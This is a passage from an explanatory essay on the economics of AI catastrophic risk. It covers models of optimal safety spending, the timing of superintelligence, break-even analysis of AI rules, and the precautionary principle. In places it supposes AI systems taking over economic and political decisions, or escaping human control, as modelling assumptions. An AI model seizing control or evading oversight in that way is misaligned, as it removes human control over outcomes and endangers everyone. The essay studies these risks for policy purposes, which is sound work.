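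The curve also leaves out the possibility that spending increases the risk. A commenter on a forum post about the paper, *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, worried that spending $100 billion a year might do so on balance, because many people who work on AI risk already accuse each other of making it worse. The commenter had not read the paper and wondered what it assumed about risk reduction per dollar. The paper does include such an assumption, but it doesn't address this worry.

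Jones's formula also does not account for timing. It depends only on the total spent by the end of the period, so money spent in the final month works as well as money spent in the first. But research takes years, and there would be too few trained people to use a sudden budget of $300 billion. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) addresses timing directly. In its model, an AI developer divides its computing power among customers, safety research and research that makes models more capable, and safety knowledge accumulates as the work continues. Moving computing power from customers to safety work early on lowers the probability of catastrophe from 25% to 14% in one case and from 75% to 51% in another. Like Jones's results, these reductions depend on the model's assumptions.

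Slowing capability research gives safety researchers more time but delays any benefits from AI. Lashkari doubts that safety spending can be separated from decisions about how fast to develop AI, since most proposals for reducing the risk affect both. In a 2024 paper, Jones studied whether to develop AI, but here he takes its development as given. In his August slides, he lists slowing down and focusing on narrow AI, such as systems for medical research, as possible strategies, but doesn't say which would work.

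### Covid-19, expert surveys and asteroids

Lashkari first objects to the pandemic comparison. Covid-19 killed identifiable people, and the cost of avoiding it was fairly well defined, whereas the danger from AI is more speculative and it is less clear what the money would pay for.

The 4% is also a poor measure of what people chose to pay. Some stayed at home to protect themselves, and some obeyed orders to close their businesses. Others lost work because suppliers or customers had disappeared, and that loss made no one safer. The 0.3% is roughly the share of the population that died despite the sacrifice, not the risk that the sacrifice removed. The number of deaths avoided is a separate figure that is much harder to estimate.

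In the interview with Gilson, Jones replies that the pandemic shows how easily large sums can be justified when lives are at stake, whether or not the country spent the right amount. That is a fair point, but it doesn't help anyone choose between spending 0.3% of GDP and spending 8%.

Lashkari suggests another comparison, climate change, whose trends are more predictable and disasters more concrete. He puts American spending on mitigation and prevention at about 0.6% to 1.2%, presumably of GDP. That range is close to Jones's 1% and far below Jones's average.

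Lashkari also questions the survey of AI researchers, because people tend to overstate small probabilities and their answers depend on how a question is framed. He quotes the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who accuses the organisers of running a panic campaign, and Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, who thinks many of the questions take the danger for granted. Jones's original argument for large spending was less vulnerable to this criticism, because his baseline risk of 1% is only a fifth of the survey's lower median. Once the units are corrected, the argument needs an estimate closer to the survey's, so the criticism matters more.

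A cautious government might respond to this uncertainty by planning for the worst plausible case, an approach Lashkari raises as ambiguity aversion. This means assuming a high risk and spending more if only the size of the risk is uncertain. But if the effectiveness of spending is also uncertain, the worst case is a high risk that money can't reduce, and the best response is to spend nothing.

Judith Chevalier, another economist who discussed the paper, accepts its main conclusion that society should invest significantly more. But in *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025), she doubts that the VSL shows what societies will pay to avoid extinction, and tests this against spending on asteroid defence. She estimates that the United States spent about $3 billion to lower the ten-year chance of an impact that would wipe out its population by 0.0012 percentage points. That avoids about 4,100 expected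 deaths at roughly $0.75 million each, a tenth of the $7.5 million Jones uses for a life ten years from now. Yet asteroid defence is popular, with only 9% of American adults in a 2023 poll saying NASA shouldn't do it.

Low spending doesn't prove that people place a low value on survival. Chevalier notes that the public may find it hard to judge small probabilities. This would be even harder for AI, because the probability itself is in dispute. Leigh argued that countries can also leave the work to others. That temptation was weaker in the pandemic, because people who stayed at home mainly protected themselves. Jones sees the same problem among AI companies, each of which has a reason to keep racing if the others will. He has suggested taxing AI chips and spending the revenue on safety research.

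### Current spending on AI safety

Estimates of actual spending are incomplete and soon out of date. The software engineer Stephen McAleese used grant databases to estimate that the world spent a little over $100 million on reducing existential risk from AI in 2024, according to *Future-proofing*, a New York Times column reprinted by DT Next. That was about 0.03% of the $300 billion that Jones's 1% would have required.

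Philanthropic funding has since grown quickly. The figures for individual funders in the *AI safety funder bulletin* add up to about $550 million in 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion in 2026. More than half of the 2026 money comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The bulletin calls many of its numbers best guesses and counts some grants twice. It also defines safety more broadly than McAleese did, so the apparent growth since 2024 partly reflects the broader definition.

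The bulletin leaves out spending by governments and AI companies. The governments' share seems small. The Alignment Project, a research fund led by Britain's AI Security Institute and supported by other governments, companies and charities, has £27 million in total, according to the institute.

The companies' share could be much larger, but they don't publish it in dollars. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that Anthropic, a leading developer, estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research computing power in one week of July 2026. The company cautioned that this percentage doesn't measure its total safety effort, because safety research usually needs less computing power than training a leading model, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). The number of people working on AI safety also seems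 small. In March 2026, Olson (2026) guessed in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that they might all fit on one transatlantic flight.

Goldman Sachs expects $581 billion of AI-related investment in the United States in 2026. If 6% of that went to safety, companies would be spending $35 billion on it, about a ninth of Jones's $310 billion. This is a generous upper limit, and the true figure must be far lower because much of the investment pays for data centres that serve customers.

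Current spending is therefore well below every amount Jones has recommended, including the $100 billion a year in his slides. Ten years at that rate would cost $1 trillion. At his discounted value of about $6.8 million for a life ten years from now, the programme would pay for itself if it lowered Americans' risk of death from AI by 0.043 percentage points, for example from 1% to 0.957%.

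## Models that also count what people alive today would gain from AI

The calculations so far include only the harm AI might do to people alive today. If only present people matter, their gains from AI should count too, including higher incomes and longer lives. A 70-year-old might reasonably accept some risk from AI in return for a good chance of a cure for the diseases of old age.

Suppose AI will either kill everyone, with probability p, or go well. Let V_AI be the value of the rest of a person's life if it goes well, and V_0 the value without AI. The gamble is worth taking if

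(1 − p) × V_AI > V_0, or p < 1 − V_0 ÷ V_AI

The highest acceptable risk in these models depends on how much AI could improve people's lives. The limit would be 50% if AI doubled the value of life, and about 9% if AI raised it by a tenth.

### Higher incomes and longer lives

Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks when a society should accept a risk of extinction in return for faster growth. In the simplest version of the model, society can run AI for as long as it likes and then switch it off. Each year of use raises consumption at a rate g and adds a probability δ of extinction. Society should stop when

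value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = g ÷ δ

In the United States, a year of life is worth about six times yearly consumption. This ratio rises as people grow richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying. If AI brings 10% yearly growth and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, society should stop using it when the ratio reaches 10, the growth rate divided by the risk. With relative risk aversion of 1, that takes 40 years, by which time consumption is 55 times as high and the accumulated risk is 33%. With relative risk aversion of 2, it takes four and a half years, and the accumulated risk is 4.4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, growth divided by risk is only 5, which is already below six, so society should never start.

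Jones also considers a single decision to adopt AI permanently or never. The table applies that model to a person who has a 1% chance of dying each year, discounts the future by a further 1% a year, and would see incomes grow by 2% a year without AI. It gives the highest one-time risk of extinction that this person should accept:

| Relative risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite growth and half the death rate |
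|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | Anything below 100% | 59% | Anything below 100% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

Jones's own planner also counts people born later. With a 2% discount rate and a population that would stay constant without AI, the limits are the same, because a lower death rate enters both calculations in the same way.

Greater wealth does little to justify the risk when relative risk aversion is 2 or more, because utility then has a ceiling. At 2, a year of life today has a utility of 6 and the ceiling is 7, so even infinite wealth could make a year only a sixth better. Some of that improvement would come from ordinary growth anyway. The ceiling doesn't limit the gain from living longer, because each extra year adds its own utility. Halving the death rate would justify a 26% risk even if AI did nothing for growth.

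With relative risk aversion of 1, utility has no upper limit, so the prospect of infinite growth justifies accepting almost certain extinction. This is a good reason to doubt that this utility function describes what people want when the stakes are so high.

### Ordinary growth and pauses

In Jones's simplest version, consumption stops growing when society switches AI off. "The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk" (Houlden, 2024) adds 2% growth without AI and spreads the risk over the years of use. With relative risk aversion close to 1, 10% growth with AI and a yearly risk of 1%, the best length of time to use AI falls from 37 years to 15. With relative risk aversion of 2 and a 5% discount rate, society should never switch AI on, because ordinary growth would bring much of the benefit without the danger.

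Houlden then considers a six-month pause for safety research, which lowers the yearly risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%. In this version AI brings 30% growth, so a pause delays large gains. The pause is worthwhile only if risk aversion is fairly low and either the discount rate is low or the research lowers the risk to 0.9%. In the best case the pause raises the value of the future by 3.27%, and in the worst cases it lowers that value by around 0.4%.

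In this model, more risk-averse people gain less from a pause meant to improve safety, because they run AI only briefly in any case and so have less use for a safer version. They can also switch AI off whenever they like, which may not be possible with a system that has escaped human control.

If society can choose the length of the pause, and each year of research lowers the yearly risk by about 10%, a five-year pause reduces that risk from 1% to 0.6% and a 13-year pause reduces it to 0.27%. Houlden's original results favoured pausing in only a few cases. In August 2025 he reported an error in his code and published a corrected version, whose results favour pausing in more cases.

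### Growiec and Prettner's limit of 0.28%

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a much stricter limit. They compare 1.75% growth without advanced AI to 30% growth after AI has taken over the main economic and political decisions. They assume that growth this fast requires a takeover, since human decision-makers would slow everything down. If the AI's goals conflict with human wellbeing, everyone dies at once. With a 3% discount rate, the highest acceptable risk is:

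| Relative risk aversion | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything below 100% |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

They prefer 1.5, which they consider realistic. (One sentence in the paper misprints the resulting limit as 0.0028%.)

The fall from 45% to 0.28% comes more from the value the model places on being alive than from risk aversion. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at a minimum level of consumption, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. For an American who consumes $56,000 a year, the minimum is $1.20 a year, and the model treats living on that amount as no better than being dead. With relative risk aversion of 1.5, this person already has 99.5% of the highest possible utility, so AI could add at most the remaining 0.5%.

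Those assumptions make a year of life worth about 430 times yearly consumption, or $24 million for an American. Jones values it at six times yearly consumption, and the Department of Health and Human Services' highest value is about $1 million. If Growiec and Prettner used Jones's ratio and changed nothing else, their limit would rise from 0.28% to about 16%.

Growiec and Prettner's main calculations also leave out longer lives, the benefit that matters most in Jones's model. They accept that fewer deaths from other causes would favour AI, but reply that AI might also create new causes of death, for example by designing pathogens.

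They also calculate what people would pay to remove the risk if AI is coming anyway. Here they set relative risk aversion to 1. The share of consumption that people would give up every year, forever, to remove an immediate risk p is

share = 1 − e^(−p × (ln C + g ÷ ρ))

C is today's consumption as a multiple of the minimum, g is growth with AI, and ρ is the discount rate. If ln C is 10.8 and g ÷ ρ is 10, removing a 1% risk is worth 19% of consumption and removing a 10% risk is worth 87.5%. The headline result of at least 10% of consumption is for two 1% risks, one of immediate extinction and one of extinction 50 years later. The share is 12% in the least favourable case tested and 25% with 30% growth and a 3% discount rate.

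This result is less sensitive to the choice of ratio than the 0.28% limit is. Replacing 10.8 with Jones's ratio of six lowers the payment for removing a 1% risk only from 19% to 15%. But people would make these payments out of the wealth that AI creates. After ten years of 30% growth they would have 20 times as much as today, and someone who gave up a quarter of that would still have 15 times as much as today. The payment also has to remove the danger completely. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on safety. That may be true, but their model doesn't include an estimate of how much safety a given sum would buy.

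### Bostrom's comparison with surgery

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) counts only existing people, although his earlier work stressed the enormous number of people who might live in the future. He compares developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing.

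The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If everyone had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence immediately would then raise life expectancy as long as the risk of extinction was below

1 − 40 ÷ 1,400 = 97%

This limit depends heavily on the 1,400 years. Bostrom finds that it would be 33% if AI added only 20 years to the average life. Discounting at 3% a year also lowers the limit, from 97% to 44%, because the later years of a very long life then count for almost nothing.

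The 97% figure also depends on valuing a year in the distant future as much as one now. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubles their remaining life or kills them, even though it leaves their expected years of life unchanged. He therefore also tests the effect of giving extra years mildly diminishing value, which makes longer waits worthwhile but does not change the overall pattern.

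A risk below the limit doesn't mean that launching today is best, because waiting might make AI safer. While people wait, 2.5% of them die each year in Bostrom's model. If safety research lowers the risk at a continuous rate r, and m_0 and m_1 are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m_0 − m_1) ÷ (m_0 + r)

If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, society should launch at a risk of about 19%. If it removes half of the risk each year, society should wait until the risk is about 3.4%.

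Bostrom expects research to go fastest just after developers have a system capable enough to launch, because they can then study the system itself. If so, the best plan is often to develop the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it widely. People who are old or ill should generally want an earlier launch than people who are young and healthy, since they have less time to wait.

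The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström was struck by Bostrom's exclusive focus on people alive today. In *Full speed ahead*, he notes that this focus is very uncharacteristic of Bostrom, and that in some versions of the model, launching immediately is optimal even at a 95% risk of extinction.

Bostrom says in a footnote that the probability of extinction can stand more generally for the expected share of humanity that dies. This creates a further problem, because the model then treats a 96% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 96 people in every 100, as long as the survivors live for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy rises in both cases, but the second sacrifices most people for the benefit of a few.

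A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that people alive today care about more than their own years of life. For example, they want their children to be happy and don't want the world to end. The commenter accepted that the calculation might be technically correct but expected people to quote it as a general argument for developing AI quickly. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences and said that he would not endorse the narrow view all things considered. He regards it as one part of a more plausible moral outlook.

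The objection about children also applies to ordinary cost-benefit analysis. If parents would pay to protect the world their children will live in, that protection benefits people alive today, and counting only the parents' own life years leaves this benefit out.

### A simulation that uses the VSL

Herzog (2024), in *Is artificial intelligence a hazardous technology?*, applies the value of a statistical life to AI regulation. At $9 million each, the lives of 8 billion people come to $72 quadrillion. In Herzog's simulation, the probability of catastrophe by 2100 is 0.002% to 0.006%, so the expected loss is $1.44 trillion to $4.32 trillion. He suggests that AI's benefits are probably larger than this loss, and favours little or no regulation for most applications and a ban on the most dangerous ones.

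The probabilities are the weak point. Herzog derives them from American productivity growth between 1950 and 2034, assuming that economic stability and AI risk are linked, but productivity figures contain no evidence about how often AI systems kill people. With Jones's baseline risk of 1%, the same multiplication gives an expected loss of $720 trillion.

The VSL of $9 million is less of a problem, although it is about nine times the OECD's average for low- and middle-income countries. Herzog doesn't put a money value on AI's benefits, so his conclusion that they exceed the expected loss is a judgement. Even if he is right, regulation may still be justified, because a rule that prevented a tenth of the deaths and reduced the benefits by a thousandth could easily be worthwhile.

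### Spending on safety and delaying AI

The gains from AI strengthen the case for safety spending and weaken the case for delay, though people who argue about AI risk often treat the two as one policy. Spending on safety research gives up some consumption to make a good outcome more likely. If AI is coming anyway, its gains make survival more valuable, which justifies more of this spending. A delay also postpones the gains, and some people will die before receiving them.

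The models of Jones and Bostrom show how large the difference can be. The first two rows below use Jones's model with relative risk aversion of 2, and the last uses Bostrom's without discounting:

| What AI brings if it goes well | Highest acceptable risk | Value of removing a point of risk, compared with AI that brings no gains | Cut in risk that would justify a one-year delay, starting from 3% |
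|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 4.9% | 1.05 times | 0.14 points |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 29% | 1.4 times | 0.6 points |
| 1,400 years of life instead of 40 | 97% | 35 times | 2.4 points |

If AI mainly makes people richer, a year's delay is worthwhile if it removes about a twentieth of a 3% risk, but if AI lets people live for 1,400 years, the delay has to remove four fifths of that risk. The case for delay among people alive today therefore depends mostly on how soon AI would lengthen their lives, which depends as much on medicine as on AI.

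The gains from AI strengthen the case for the $10 billion of AI safety research and governance that Shulman and Thornley propose, provided that this work doesn't slow AI down. They strengthen the case for very large budgets less. In the corrected version of Jones's 2025 spending model, optimal spending at a 1% risk is zero unless a life is valued at more than about $24 million. Halving the death rate would raise the value of a life from $10 million to only about $14 million, which is still below that threshold.

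The limits of 4.9%, 0.28% and 97% come from comparing launching AI now with never having it, so they apply to a permanent ban. A government that rejects a ban may still want a delay, and Houlden's pauses and Bostrom's waiting times apply directly to that choice. Growiec and Prettner's payments of 10% or more are the most that people would pay to remove the danger, not the best size for a budget.

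In practice, a delay could also do more harm than these models assume. Bostrom warns that development might move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. Computer hardware might keep improving during a pause, making later progress faster and more dangerous. He also worries that a temporary pause could become permanent.

Spending and delay can still work together, because a delay helps only if somebody makes AI safer in the meantime. In Bostrom's undiscounted model with a starting risk of 50%, society should launch immediately if research removes only 1% of the remaining risk each year, because people would die waiting for very little improvement. If research removes 10% a year, the best delay is 9.4 years. If more money or better methods raised that rate to 50%, the best delay would fall to 3.9 years and the risk at launch from about 19% to 3.4%.

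## Break-even analysis when the probability is unknown

Nobody can measure how much a safeguard lowers the probability of an AI catastrophe. Break-even analysis leaves that number open and calculates how large it would have to be:

break-even risk reduction = cost of the measure ÷ money value of the loss

If a safeguard costs $1 billion and the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the safeguard breaks even if it lowers the probability of the catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. An official who is confident that the reduction would be larger than that can approve the safeguard without knowing whether the true figure is 0.2 points or 2. Posner instead divided existing budgets by the cost of a disaster to infer how likely the disaster would have to be for current spending to make sense.

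Circular A-4 recommends break-even analysis, which it also calls threshold analysis, when an agency can't put a figure on an important benefit. The Department of Homeland Security has used it for rules against terrorism, because major attacks are too rare for past frequencies to be a good guide. Analysts describe attacks of different sizes, value the deaths and damage in each, and work out how often the rule would have to prevent one to break even.

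Terrorists can adapt to a safeguard, so its effect is easy to overestimate. If guards protect one airport and attackers go to another, the risk at the first airport falls much further than the national risk. Similarly, someone who can't get help with a pathogen from one AI model may try a different one. Analysts therefore have to compare the break-even figure with the fall in total risk after people have adapted.

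### A rule that costs $1 billion a year

Suppose a rule requires developers to test their models for dangerous abilities, at a cost of $1 billion a year. A life counts as $10 million, as before. The costs and benefits fall in the same year, so they need no discounting.

The smallest event in this example kills 50 people and does $1 billion of damage, the two figures in the state AI laws. Its total cost is $1.5 billion, so the rule has to prevent two such events every three years. The table shows how often the rule would have to prevent this and three larger events, or the cut in yearly probability it would have to achieve:

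| Event | Life at $10 million | Same, with an exponent of 1.1 on deaths | Life at $6.6 million | Life at $1.34 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 deaths and $1 billion of damage | 2 every 3 years | 4 every 7 years | 3 every 4 years | 15 every 16 years |
| $1 trillion outage with no deaths | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 million deaths | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 6,600 | 1 in 1,300 |
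| 183 million American deaths | 1 in 1.8 million | 1 in 12 million | 1 in 1.2 million | 1 in 250,000 |

The last event is the American share of a global catastrophe that kills five of every nine people. The exponent is the catastrophe-aversion premium discussed earlier. The $6.6 million figure is the health department's low estimate of the value of a statistical life, and $1.34 million is the estimated lost earnings of a worker with 20 working years left.

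The premium makes the required cut almost seven times smaller for the largest event but barely changes it for the smallest. Valuing lives by lost earnings makes the required cut about 7.5 times larger for the two events that consist only of deaths. People's estimates of how well a rule works may differ by much more. If one expert thinks the testing rule would lower the yearly chance of a million deaths by 1 in 1,000 and another thinks 1 in 10 million, the rule is worth its cost under the first estimate but not the second, whichever column of the table is used.

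The rule may also prevent several kinds of event, and the benefits of preventing each kind add up. If it prevented one of the smallest events every three years, that would be worth $500 million a year. It would then need to reduce the chance of a million deaths by only 1 in 20,000 to cover the rest of its cost.

### Comparing the required cut with the danger

A rule can't remove more risk than there is. If the testing rule would stop a tenth of all AI-assisted epidemics that kill a million people, the yearly chance of such an epidemic has to be at least 1 in 1,000 for the rule to break even on that danger alone. If it would stop half of them, 1 in 5,000 is enough.

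For small events, experience can show whether the danger is large enough for the rule to break even. The rule has to prevent two of the smallest events every three years, so without it they must happen at least that often. If they occurred at random at that rate, the chance of seeing none in ten years would be about 1 in 800. A government that had seen no such event in ten years without the rule could therefore be fairly sure that the rule would not pay for itself by preventing them, unless AI had since become much more dangerous.

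Ten quiet years are almost no help with the larger events. If a million-death epidemic has a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000, the chance of getting through a decade without one is 99.9%. The analyst has to rely on forecasts, and these differ widely. Ord's estimate for AI, spread evenly over the century, is about 0.1% a year, and the rule would have to remove only about 1/1,900 of that to break even on 183 million deaths. The superforecasters' 0.01% by 2030 works out at about 0.00125% a year, of which the rule would have to remove at least 4%. (Their definition of a catastrophe included events with far fewer deaths, which makes the true requirement higher.)

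An analyst can also break the required cut into steps. Imagine that one group a year tries to cause an epidemic with the help of an AI model, and that 1% of these attempts would kill a million people. Half of the groups use a model that the rule covers, the rule's tests lead developers to block a fifth of those, and half of the blocked groups fail to find a substitute. The fall in the yearly probability is then

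1 × 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000

This is five times the break-even cut, so the rule is worth $5 billion a year. If only 0.1% of attempts would succeed, the cut falls to 1 in 20,000 and the rule no longer breaks even. All these inputs are invented, but researchers can investigate some of the real values. Developers can test how reliably their models refuse dangerous requests, and outside researchers can check whether other models give the same help. The share of attempts that would succeed is still a judgement, but specialists in biology can now debate it separately.

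### RAND's two studies

Two RAND studies apply this kind of reasoning to AI. One is *Valuing and Assessing Prevention and Preparedness for Potential Artificial Intelligence Disasters* (2025), by Brian Jackson and David Frelinger. It considers what would have to be true for the benefits of prevention, mitigation and response to justify their costs, according to the summary on RAND's *September 11 2001 Terrorist Attacks* page.

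In his later paper on AI competition, Jackson says that he and Frelinger built their scenarios from past cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters. The costs run from millions of dollars to billions or more. Even the largest of these incidents was much smaller than a national or global catastrophe.

Break-even analysis is easiest for incidents of this size because there are real losses to compare them with. Jackson puts the cost of the CrowdStrike outage at more than $5 billion for American companies and about $13 billion worldwide. The $1 billion testing rule would break even if it prevented one similar AI failure every 13 years, or every five years if only American losses counted. If each incident cost $1 million, the rule would have to prevent 1,000 a year.

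Mitigation and response need a different calculation from prevention, because they reduce the damage and leave the probability of the event unchanged:

break-even probability = yearly cost ÷ damage avoided when the event happens

Jackson recommends that operators of power grids and other infrastructure keep the ability to run their systems without AI. Suppose these fallbacks cost $1 billion a year to maintain and would reduce the damage from a $1 trillion outage by a tenth, or $100 billion. They break even if the yearly probability of such an outage is 1 in 100.

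That is a high probability for an AI failure alone, but a fallback may also help after a storm or an ordinary cyberattack, so the analyst can add the probabilities of all these causes. Jackson calls such measures "dual-use protections" and gives biosecurity as another example, since it also protects against natural diseases. Long records of natural diseases and storms make the estimate less speculative. Many of these measures also work before anyone knows whether a person or an AI system caused the incident.

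A safeguard can pass a national break-even test and still be a poor investment for each company. If failures spread between connected businesses, a company that limits what its AI agents can do also protects its customers and suppliers, but it pays the whole cost. The company may also gain little from those limits if its suppliers take no precautions. Jackson notes that researchers saw the same problem in infrastructure protection after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and suggested that businesses coordinate their precautions.

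RAND's other study, *Reality Checking a Major National R&D Investment in AI Trustworthiness, Safety, and Security* (2026), uses break-even analysis to examine whether a major national research funding programme could be justified under various plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs. This description comes from Society Speaks' Korean-language discussion page, *인공지능 신뢰성, 안전성 및 보안에 대한 주요 국가 R&D 투자 현실 검증* (2026).

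Including economic benefits makes a large difference, because research that makes AI more trustworthy might also make it more useful. Suppose a programme costs $10 billion. If its only benefit were to help prevent an epidemic that would kill a million people, it would have to lower the probability of the epidemic by 1 in 1,000 to break even. But if more reliable AI also raised American output by 0.01%, or $3 billion a year, the programme would pay for itself in less than four years even if it prevented no catastrophe.

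Break-even analysis also needs an estimate of the loss, which the terrorism-insurance exercise described earlier could provide. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes that the government run this exercise for the most severe AI risks. The existing scenarios it describes include a cyberattack on several cloud-computing platforms and a bomb in a shipping container that destroys much of a port. An agency could use the insurers' loss estimates in a break-even analysis even if nobody agreed on the probability.

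### Why almost any measure can pass

When the loss is very large, the break-even reduction in risk becomes too small to be a useful test. No study could detect a fall of 1 in 1.8 million in the yearly chance of a global catastrophe, so no study could distinguish a rule that does nothing from one that barely breaks even. Supporters of either rule can say that such a small reduction is surely believable.

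Two opposite policies can both pass a break-even test. For example, one rule might force developers to publish their models so that outside researchers can find the dangers, while another might ban publication so that criminals can't get the models. Suppose each costs $1 billion a year and has a plausible explanation of how it would save lives. To break even, each needs to reduce the risk by only 1 in 1.8 million, but if publishing models lowers the risk on balance, banning publication raises it.

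The small risk reductions required of individual rules add up. A thousand rules that each cost $1 billion a year would together cost $1 trillion a year. To break even, they would have to lower the yearly probability of 183 million American deaths by about 0.055 percentage points, roughly half the total yearly risk implied by Ord's estimate for AI. An official who approved the rules one at a time might never notice that the combined reduction was implausible.

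A measure might also increase the danger. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* argues that drastic interventions based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligent AI would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. It recommends resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks and treats reducing uncertainty as an important policy goal in its own right.

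A small calculation supports the second recommendation. Suppose the $1 billion rule has a 60% chance of lowering the yearly probability of a million deaths by 3 in 10,000, and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected cut is

0.6 × 0.0003 − 0.4 × 0.0003 = 0.00006

This is worth $600 million a year, so the rule fails. An analyst who considered only the good outcome would have valued it at $3 billion. Suppose research could establish beforehand whether the rule would lower the risk. The government would adopt the rule only if it did, for a net gain of $2 billion a year. There is a 60% chance of that result, so the research is worth up to $1.2 billion for each year the rule would be in force.

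Break-even analysis is most useful for rejecting measures. If a rule can break even only by preventing more incidents than occur, or by removing more risk than even worried experts believe exists, it fails regardless of how it is supposed to work. A measure that passes easily still needs separate evidence that it reduces the danger, and should be compared with other uses of the same money.

### Sunstein's alternatives

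Cass Sunstein, who ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations from 2009 to 2012, supports break-even analysis when an agency has some evidence about the range of possible benefits. He has also considered what officials should do when they can't assign probabilities at all, a situation economists call Knightian uncertainty.

One option is maximin, which means choosing the policy whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Sunstein considers it reasonable in some cases where the worst outcome is catastrophic and avoiding it would not cost too much. But he warns against using it generally, since it can require huge sacrifices to avoid extremely unlikely harms.

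Maximin suits a policy that removes the worst outcome altogether. Most AI safeguards only make that outcome less likely, and for these the method gives an odd answer. The table shows the total cost of adopting or rejecting the $1 billion rule in four situations, where the possible event is an epidemic that kills a million people:

| Situation | Cost with the rule | Cost without the rule |
|---|---|---|
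| No epidemic either way | $1 billion | $0 |
| The rule prevents an epidemic | $1 billion | $10,000 billion |
| An epidemic happens despite the rule | $10,001 billion | $10,000 billion |
| The rule causes an epidemic | $10,001 billion | $0 |

The worst case with the rule is $1 billion worse than the worst case without it, so an official who followed maximin would reject the rule.

Another method from decision theory, minimax regret, compares each choice with what would have been best in the same situation. If the official considers only the first three rows, the largest possible regret is the wasted $1 billion from adopting the rule and $9,999 billion from rejecting it, so the official would adopt it. Adding the fourth row raises the largest regret from adopting the rule to $10,001 billion and reverses the decision. Because the method doesn't use probabilities, even a single far-fetched story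 about how the rule might backfire can change the decision.

Under Sunstein's more moderate proposals, a government can pay somewhat more than the expected loss for protection against a catastrophe, as a household does when it insures its home. If the harm would be irreversible, the government can also pay to keep its options open while it learns more. Both proposals still require a rough idea of the probability, because without one the government can't judge whether the premium is reasonable. They suit measures like incident reporting, which costs little and may improve later decisions.

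### The case for precaution

The precautionary principle is a legal approach to the same problem. The legal scholars Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) apply it to AI in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*. Under the version they use, governments should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone preventive measures if delay could have irreversible consequences. Druzin and his colleagues argue that this is already a general principle of international law and that, together with the right to life in human rights law, it obliges states to reduce the risk that AI will cause human extinction.

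Druzin and colleagues' argument does not depend on a high probability of extinction. They write that most experts who warn of extinction regard the risk as unclear and therefore think it can't be dismissed. Waiting for better evidence is reasonable when a government can learn from the first few accidents and repair the damage, but after an extinction nobody would be left to learn. If a government required proof of this danger before acting, the proof would therefore come too late.

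This is a good reason to act under uncertainty, but it doesn't determine how much a government should do. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate the principle's exact content. The duty they describe could require anything from a reporting rule to a ban on advanced AI, and the costs of these measures differ enormously.

Sunstein's main objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle is that precautions carry risks too. A government that must avoid every action that might cause serious harm can neither permit a technology nor prohibit it. An official who applied the principle only to the dangers of AI would be assuming that the deaths caused by delaying it didn't matter.

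The principle is easiest to apply when a precaution is cheap and reversible. A reporting rule that proves useless can be repealed after a few years at little cost. A ban on advanced AI could also be repealed, but that would not help people who had died waiting for a treatment the ban delayed. The larger and more lasting the sacrifice a precaution requires, the more an official needs an estimate of how much risk it removes.

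### Official assessments of AI rules

The European Commission's official assessment of the AI Act, published with the proposed law in April 2021, did not put a money value on an AI catastrophe. It estimated companies' compliance costs in euros but described the benefits for safety and fundamental rights mostly in words.

The proposal focused on particular uses of AI, such as hiring and medical devices. Lawmakers added the rules on general-purpose models and their "systemic risks" during later negotiations, so the Commission's original figures did not cover them. Druzin and colleagues argue that even the final law does not directly address the risk of extinction, although it requires ways to shut some systems down safely.

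Executive Order 12866 applies only to US federal agencies, so it did not require the legislatures of California, New York or Illinois to compare costs and benefits before they passed laws on catastrophic risk.

A federal agency writing a similar rule could include a break-even table under the current version of Circular A-4, even if it followed the EPA's approach to soot and ozone and put no money value on the benefits. It could report that a $1 billion rule would pay for itself by lowering the yearly chance of a million deaths by 1 in 10,000, and then give its evidence that the rule would do so.
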